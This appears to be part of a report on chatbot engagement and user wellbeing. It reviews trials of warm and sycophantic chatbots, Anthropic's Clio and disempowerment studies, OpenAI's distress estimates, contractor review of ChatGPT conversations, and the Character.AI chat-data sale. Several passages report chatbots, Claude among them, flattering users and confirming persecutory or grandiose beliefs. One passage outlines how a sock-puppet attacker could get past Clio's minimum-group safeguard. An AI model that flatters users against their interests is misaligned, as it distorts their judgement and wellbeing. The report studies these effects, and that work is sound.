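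The results call for caution for other reasons too. Participants knew which group they were in, and the bonus for complying was $80 for two weeks without AI but $5.71 for one day. About 86% of the 14-day group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an assistant. Task completion, the measure that looked best for search engines and coding agents, doesn't capture whether an assistant has replaced this kind of contact. Logs would show a good recipe as a completed task, even if the user would otherwise have called their mother for it.

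### Kirk's trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner and kept the amount of use roughly constant. They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who started the conversations, 91% reached the last day.

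The researchers trained a steering vector to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding this one made the model warm and personal, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers used five strengths of the vector, from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

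| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable (0 to 100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful (0 to 100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
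| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

The trial was large enough to give a narrow 95% interval for the effect on emotional health, −0.05 to +0.05, so a month with a warm chatbot probably had no effect, or a very small one, compared with a month with a cold one. People who discussed their feelings all month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had only one session with the chatbot, the policy group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed. Talking about feelings may therefore have failed to help more than it did harm, but this explanation is uncertain because people weren't assigned to the two trials at random.

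### Liking a chatbot and wanting to return

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but in addiction a person can crave a drug more while enjoying it less.

In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because people had begun to like the cold versions more. Yet sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warm chatbots. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell, so the growing attachment doesn't look like a deepening friendship.

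A return visit is evidence that a user wanted to use the chatbot again. Under the revealed-preference argument, it is also evidence of benefit. But if wanting can grow while enjoyment fades and wellbeing stays flat, retention and other metrics based on return visits could rise without the chatbot doing its users any good.

A one-day A/B test could also have been misleading, because it would have measured the warm chatbots when they were most appealing and would not have shown that almost two-thirds of their advantage was temporary. User ratings might not have corrected the mistake, since people found the moderately warm setting of +0.5 most appealing and also became most attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, not far from that setting.

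The trial didn't test whether people would return freely, because the sessions were scheduled and paid. The researchers inferred how much participants wanted the chatbot from their sadness at parting, their stated intentions, and whether they gave up extra time at the end to say goodbye. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, but warm chatbots didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. People would also be sad to lose a chatbot that was good for them.

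The researchers also classified individuals by how their liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of people, so their return visits would at least indicate that they enjoyed the chatbot. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. A warm chatbot produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots compared with 21% with cold ones. Noisy ratings or the approaching end of the study probably explain much of the pattern, since it appeared in about a fifth of people even with chatbots designed to be cold. Combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companions, produced one additional case for every 11 people.

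### Why the trials disagree

Some trials have found clear benefits, and many of the apparent contradictions between trials arise because researchers measured outcomes at different times. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than YouTube or video games. De Freitas describes this as emotional relief that comes from brief interactions.

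The relief people get from a chatbot may not last. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia release, describes a trial with 296 first-year students. Each day for two weeks, they texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But after the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

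Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal at reducing loneliness, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on loneliness or social health when comparing three weeks of companion chatbot use with word games. The chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. This could mean that the chatbot encouraged them or left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

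*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults spent 20 minutes discussing either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o. About 76% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, but after two to three weeks the problem group's wellbeing was no better than the hobby group's (difference −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). In both groups, people who followed the advice had improved more than people who ignored it. This may be because people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better, so the difference does not prove that the advice worked.

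Some chatbots may still help people, despite these null results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial with a seven-day follow-up, which found a sustained fall in distress after one session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. Luettgau's team tested much less focused help, from an ordinary assistant that people could use for whatever they brought to it.

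The clearest harm from a chatbot's manner was to people's satisfaction with their social lives, not to their general wellbeing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others and their general mood was no different, so a trial that measured only mood would have missed the effect. The effect may have been larger than usual because the researchers chose situations in which agreeing with the user could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending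 a friendship.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. These were fairly good conditions for revealing preferences, because people chose freely among chatbots they had just tried, and most picked the version that had made people less satisfied with their friends. However, each trial conversation lasted only three turns, and people might choose differently after three weeks.

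The Vancouver trial does provide some evidence that people return to what helps them. Texting a fellow student was the only activity that reduced loneliness, and the students who did it were the most likely to continue after the study ended. But students were more likely to continue with the chatbot than with the journal, although neither had reduced loneliness. Perhaps they continued with the chatbot because it improved their mood, which is also a benefit, though not the one the trial was testing for.

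### How to test an engagement metric

None of these trials tested whether a particular engagement metric predicts benefit, but *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small pilot, came close. It compared three ways of teaching mindfulness to 45 people over 30 days: a web page, a general chatbot, and a specialised chatbot that added guidance and practice scenarios. People with the specialised chatbot kept to the programme best, and they had more turns and longer conversations than people with the general one. The groups differed less clearly in how they said they felt. But each group had only about 15 people, so the pilot could easily have missed a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, and the extra engagement may still have helped.

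A proper test would change the metric for randomly chosen users and check whether their lives change too. Meta's label, for example, is whether a user returns within six hours. Finding that users who return are happier would prove little, for the same reasons that heavy use is hard to interpret. Similarly, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that two drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

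The test also needs several versions of the chatbot, because a developer can raise the same metric in different ways. These invented results show what it might find:

| Version, compared with the current one | Returns within six hours | Life satisfaction after six months (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate answers | +2% | +0.05 |
| Daily reminders | +3% | 0.00 |
| More flattery | +4% | −0.05 |

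Every version increases return visits, but ranking the versions by this metric puts them in exactly the wrong order. Researchers who tested only the first version would have concluded that return visits are a good sign.

Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. That is more than any of the trials above had in total, but fewer than Chai put in each group of its 30-day tests. One group should keep the current version throughout, because people's views of a chatbot change as they get used to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and found that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed.

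Six months is a guess at how long such a trial should run, but a few weeks is probably too short. In Zhao's trial, people who had gone without AI for 14 days felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but this difference appeared only at the follow-up two weeks later. The researchers would also have to keep in touch by email or phone with people who stop using the chatbot.

Trials should measure at least some outcomes outside the app that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used step counts to judge a chatbot that coached people to exercise. People with the more empathetic version tended to walk more, but their questionnaire answers hardly differed from those of other participants. A developer who relied on ratings would have seen little reason to prefer that version. For a general assistant, equivalent measures might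 be hours of sleep, time spent with other people, or whether a student passed the course.

A trial that knowingly gives some participants a version of a chatbot that might be bad for them should get their consent and let them withdraw. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm and told them at the end what the study had been about.

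## Companies' analyses of private conversations

Chatbot companies already have a record of what their users write, so they can study engagement without recruiting the thousands of volunteers a long trial needs. They can use that record to learn things that usage counts don't show, such as whether someone came back with a new task or because they think the chatbot is a spirit. The companies still measure engagement from logged behaviour, but they look at what people write as well as how often. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so reading the conversations can be an intrusion even when the purpose is to protect users.

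### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, by having AI models read them instead of staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that human reviewers would see users' sensitive information and sometimes distressing material, and that no team could read the millions of messages people send each day.

A user might mention his name, his address and his daughter's asthma when he asks Claude to help him write to his landlord about damp.

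| Step | What Clio does | What is left of his conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Takes a sample of conversations | All of it |
| Extraction | A model summarises the request without private details | "Draft a complaint to a landlord about damp" |
| Grouping | Software puts similar summaries together | One of 400 summaries about housing repairs |
| Minimum count | Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts | One of 400 |
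| Description | A model reads examples from the group and writes a title and summary, again without private details | "Write letters about housing repairs" |
| Audit | A model checks the description and removes the group if it reveals anything private | "Write letters about housing repairs" |

To group the summaries, Clio converts each one into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means assigns each list to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts can see how large each group is and compare groups by other features, such as language or number of turns.

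Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, but recognising a topic is probably much easier than recognising a delusion. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is a poor reason for a company not to do it.

### What could still identify someone

Anthropic defines private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. But Clio has no formal guarantee like differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and test the result. In an analysis of 5,000 Claude conversations, none of the final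 groups of conversations contained private information.

That is encouraging, but the test was smaller than it sounds, because leaks would appear in the descriptions of groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. At that size, 5,000 conversations make at most 100 groups. Finding no leaks in 100 groups is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 3%, so a run that produced 2,000 groups could include about 60 leaks.

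The minimum count also offers less protection against a deliberate attacker. If the minimum is 50 accounts, an attacker could open 49 and fill them with conversations like the one he thinks his target had. The target's conversation might then bring the group up to the minimum, and its details might appear in the description. The attacker would need to see Clio's output, and the models that write and check the descriptions might still keep those details out.

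A group of conversations can reveal private information even if nobody attacks it. Suppose 60 nurses at one hospital ask a chatbot how to report the same surgeon. A description of their conversations that mentions nurses reporting a surgeon would name nobody, but a manager who read it might guess where they worked.

These safeguards limit what analysts see, but the company still holds the original conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, and banned them. That seems a good use, but it also shows that the company can trace a group back to the accounts in it.

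### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, again with a method designed to protect privacy. They looked for disempowerment, where relying on an assistant leaves people with a less accurate picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that are less their own. In some conversations, Claude used emphatic flattery to confirm users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a grandiose identity. In others, it passed definitive moral judgement on people outside the conversation, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

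Severe forms occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, so the overall rate depends on what people use the assistant for. If a tenth of conversations are personal and 0.5% of those are severe, against 0.01% of the rest, the overall rate is about 0.06%. A companion app with the same behaviour could have a rate eight times as high if all its conversations were personal.

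The study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversations could weaken someone's judgement, but a transcript can't show whether they did. For example, a man who sends his estranged brother a letter exactly as Claude wrote it may have given up his own voice or finally managed to say what he meant.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with their long-term empowerment. The finding makes OpenAI's decision to train on thumbs ratings look riskier, since Claude users approved of some of the answers most likely to do harm. Part of the difference could come from the topic, if people rate personal conversations more generously than help with a spreadsheet.

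Disempowerment potential also became more common over time. The models may have gotten worse, but people may simply have begun to bring them more personal problems.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI estimated 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

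Events this rare are hard to count, because a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real cases. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags 63 people correctly and about 100 wrongly, for a measured rate of 0.163%, more than twice the true one. Researchers who know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct for this:

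true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.07%. But if the false-alarm rate is 0.15%, the same calculation gives a true rate of only about 0.014%. People would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary users' conversations by hand to tell those two false-alarm rates apart, and automated analysis is supposed to avoid that intrusion.

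An analysis of conversations can also miss people who are ill, since someone in a manic episode may only ask ChatGPT for recipes. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, and pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Those percentages include people who are only susceptible, so they don't show that OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is too low.

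OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so the two companies' rates can't be compared directly. If every user had 20 conversations, and 0.07% of users had one worrying conversation each, 0.0035% of conversations would be worrying. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some users would have become ill anyway. The figure dates from after GPT-5 replaced the sycophantic versions, so it doesn't measure how many people showed signs of illness in the spring.

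### The case for reading, and the case against

OpenAI learned of the problem in March 2025, when people emailed Altman and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

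Privacy can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't routinely look for users' distress. Its investigators were already looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company had used software to look for emotional signs in millions of conversations for its study with MIT. It therefore had the means to look for distress, and not doing so gave users no more privacy.

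Even an inaccurate classifier might have helped, because a company can run the same one before and after an update. In the example above, a 50% rise in real cases would increase the number of flags from about 163 to 194 per 100,000 users. That rise might not be detectable in a sample of 100,000, but it would be clear in a sample of a million. Someone would still have to check that the new model's style hadn't changed the false-alarm rate.

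One argument against companies reading private conversations is that people may ask a chatbot about an affair, an abortion or a suicidal thought because no person will know. If users learn that companies look for such things, some will stop asking, and those with the most to hide may also need the most help. A record that someone showed signs of mania could hurt them in a custody dispute or a job application, especially if the classifier was wrong. The EU's restrictions on emotion recognition don't apply to these analyses because they cover biometric data, not text.

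The requirements for an analysis depend on whether the company wants to measure how common a problem is or identify the people who have it. To learn whether distress doubled after an update, it needs only a count and can then delete the individual labels. Helping a particular person requires better evidence and clearer permission, because the company has to identify them, keep the result for at least a while and act on it.

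OpenAI now does some of the second kind of work. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a system that looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves. Trained reviewers then decide whether to warn a parent, who doesn't see the conversation. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested the system with four accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to parents' accounts. After the testers asked about suicide and self-harm, the British and Irish parents got alerts in under 15 minutes, but the American and Canadian parents got none. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the system fails, but the test shows that a teenager can give up some privacy without getting the protection.

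### What users have agreed to

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it analyse aggregated, anonymised conversations, and the Clio study left out business customers. Most companies rely on a similar policy, which gives them legal permission. But few people read these policies, and someone who accepted one to get help with an essay may not have expected the company to look for signs of mania a year later.

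Asking users for separate consent would be fairer, but it would make the figures less reliable. If 10% of users agreed to take part, but only 5% of those in a crisis did, the measured rate of crises would be half the true one. For counts that identify nobody, a prominent notice and an easy way to opt out seem a reasonable compromise. Companies should get separate consent before letting anyone read a user's conversations or attaching a lasting label to an individual.

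Permission to analyze conversations for one purpose can also turn into permission to analyze them for others. Anthropic uses Clio both to describe how people use Claude and to find accounts that break its rules. A company could use the same classifier to find lonely users in order to protect them or to sell them a subscription.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot recalculate OpenAI's 0.07% or draw another sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from Anthropic. Each company chooses what to look for and whether to publish what it finds. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data even when releasing it would be in the public interest. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a study that reflects badly on its own product, but outsiders cannot know about studies that a company kept to itself.

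Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute for companies' private data. The Clio team examined two of them and found that WildChat contained many requests for image prompts and LMSYS-1M-Chat contained many attempts to test what models could do. Publishing more representative conversations would let outsiders check the companies' work but would reduce users' privacy, as Chai's release did.

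In a less intrusive arrangement, the company would run the classifier, while outside researchers would write its instructions and see only the counts. The researchers could measure the classifier's errors on conversations from users who had agreed to let people read them. They would still have to trust the company to run the classifier on a fair sample, or send an auditor to watch.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

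In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts, which included sensitive personal information. One person who worked with the prompts didn't think users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

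Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The number is plausible, since 300 contractors who each read 50 conversations a day would get through a million in 67 working days.

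OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Reviewers don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI says on its Privacy Filter page that this model, which strips out personal information, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. It is much harder to disguise someone whose circumstances identify them, such as the only vet on a small island, than to remove a name.

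OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked where it tells users that people may read their conversations, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued in a different privacy suit that a user consented to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy. If OpenAI makes the same argument here, the case may depend on the wording of its policy and settings when the two users wrote their messages.

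Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic told reporters that it does so for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Users are more likely to learn about human review from such a setting or notice than from a help page.

European law may be stricter about this. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The case didn't involve OpenAI, but on that reasoning, removing usernames wouldn't excuse the company from telling users about the contractors.

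The contractors' work also has a purpose that many users would support. The documents Cox saw show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. A person reading a whole conversation can notice flattery that a user would reward with a thumbs-up. OpenAI could get much of that benefit from users who had agreed to have their conversations read, perhaps in exchange for a cheaper subscription, although those conversations might be less candid.

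Children can't give the same kind of agreement as adults. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its plan to sell its assets raised the question of whether the buyer would get users' conversations. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on what the company could sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., made the same request.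 The company replied that its privacy policy already permits the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

The opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. It offered $10 million for a package that Brinsa says includes the app, its AI models, user accounts, advertising data and the chats. The company will complete the purchase only if the court allows the transfer without new consent from users. Disney is bidding $20 million for a separate technology licence, which Character.AI says would give Disney no access to user data.

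Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to them, the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The bid, which also covers the app and its models, is less than 48 cents per account. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the bid as the start of an auction only on condition that the backer be named. The company then identified the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors.

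Dupré's report of 2 December lists IP addresses, locations and "risk scores" alongside the chat logs. If any of those scores reflect signs of distress, a buyer would get Character.AI's guesses about users' mental state as well as what the users wrote. Dupré described the sale as still pending.

Character.AI's legal argument has some support in its policy. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes allows the company to disclose "certain information" in connection with a merger or a "sale of company assets". Inside Privacy describes an earlier dispute in which federal and state authorities sued the toy seller Toysmart, which had tried in 2000 to sell a database of 250,000 customers after promising never to share their information. Character.AI's case looks more like the 2011 liquidation of the bookseller Borders, where regulators questioned whether the privacy policy had given customers enough warning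 of a sale. But a year of conversations with a companion reveals far more than a toy order, and the phrase "certain information" only vaguely warns a 14-year-old that a stranger may buy those conversations.

Some users may want their chat histories transferred to the buyer. If the buyer kept the app running without them, these users' companions would have forgotten everything, and XiaoIce's fans felt betrayed by a smaller change. The court could protect both these users and those who object by having the company email each person to ask for consent, with a parent's agreement for minors, and delete the chats of anyone who refused or didn't reply. That would probably lower the sale price, since many old accounts belong to people who would never answer the email.
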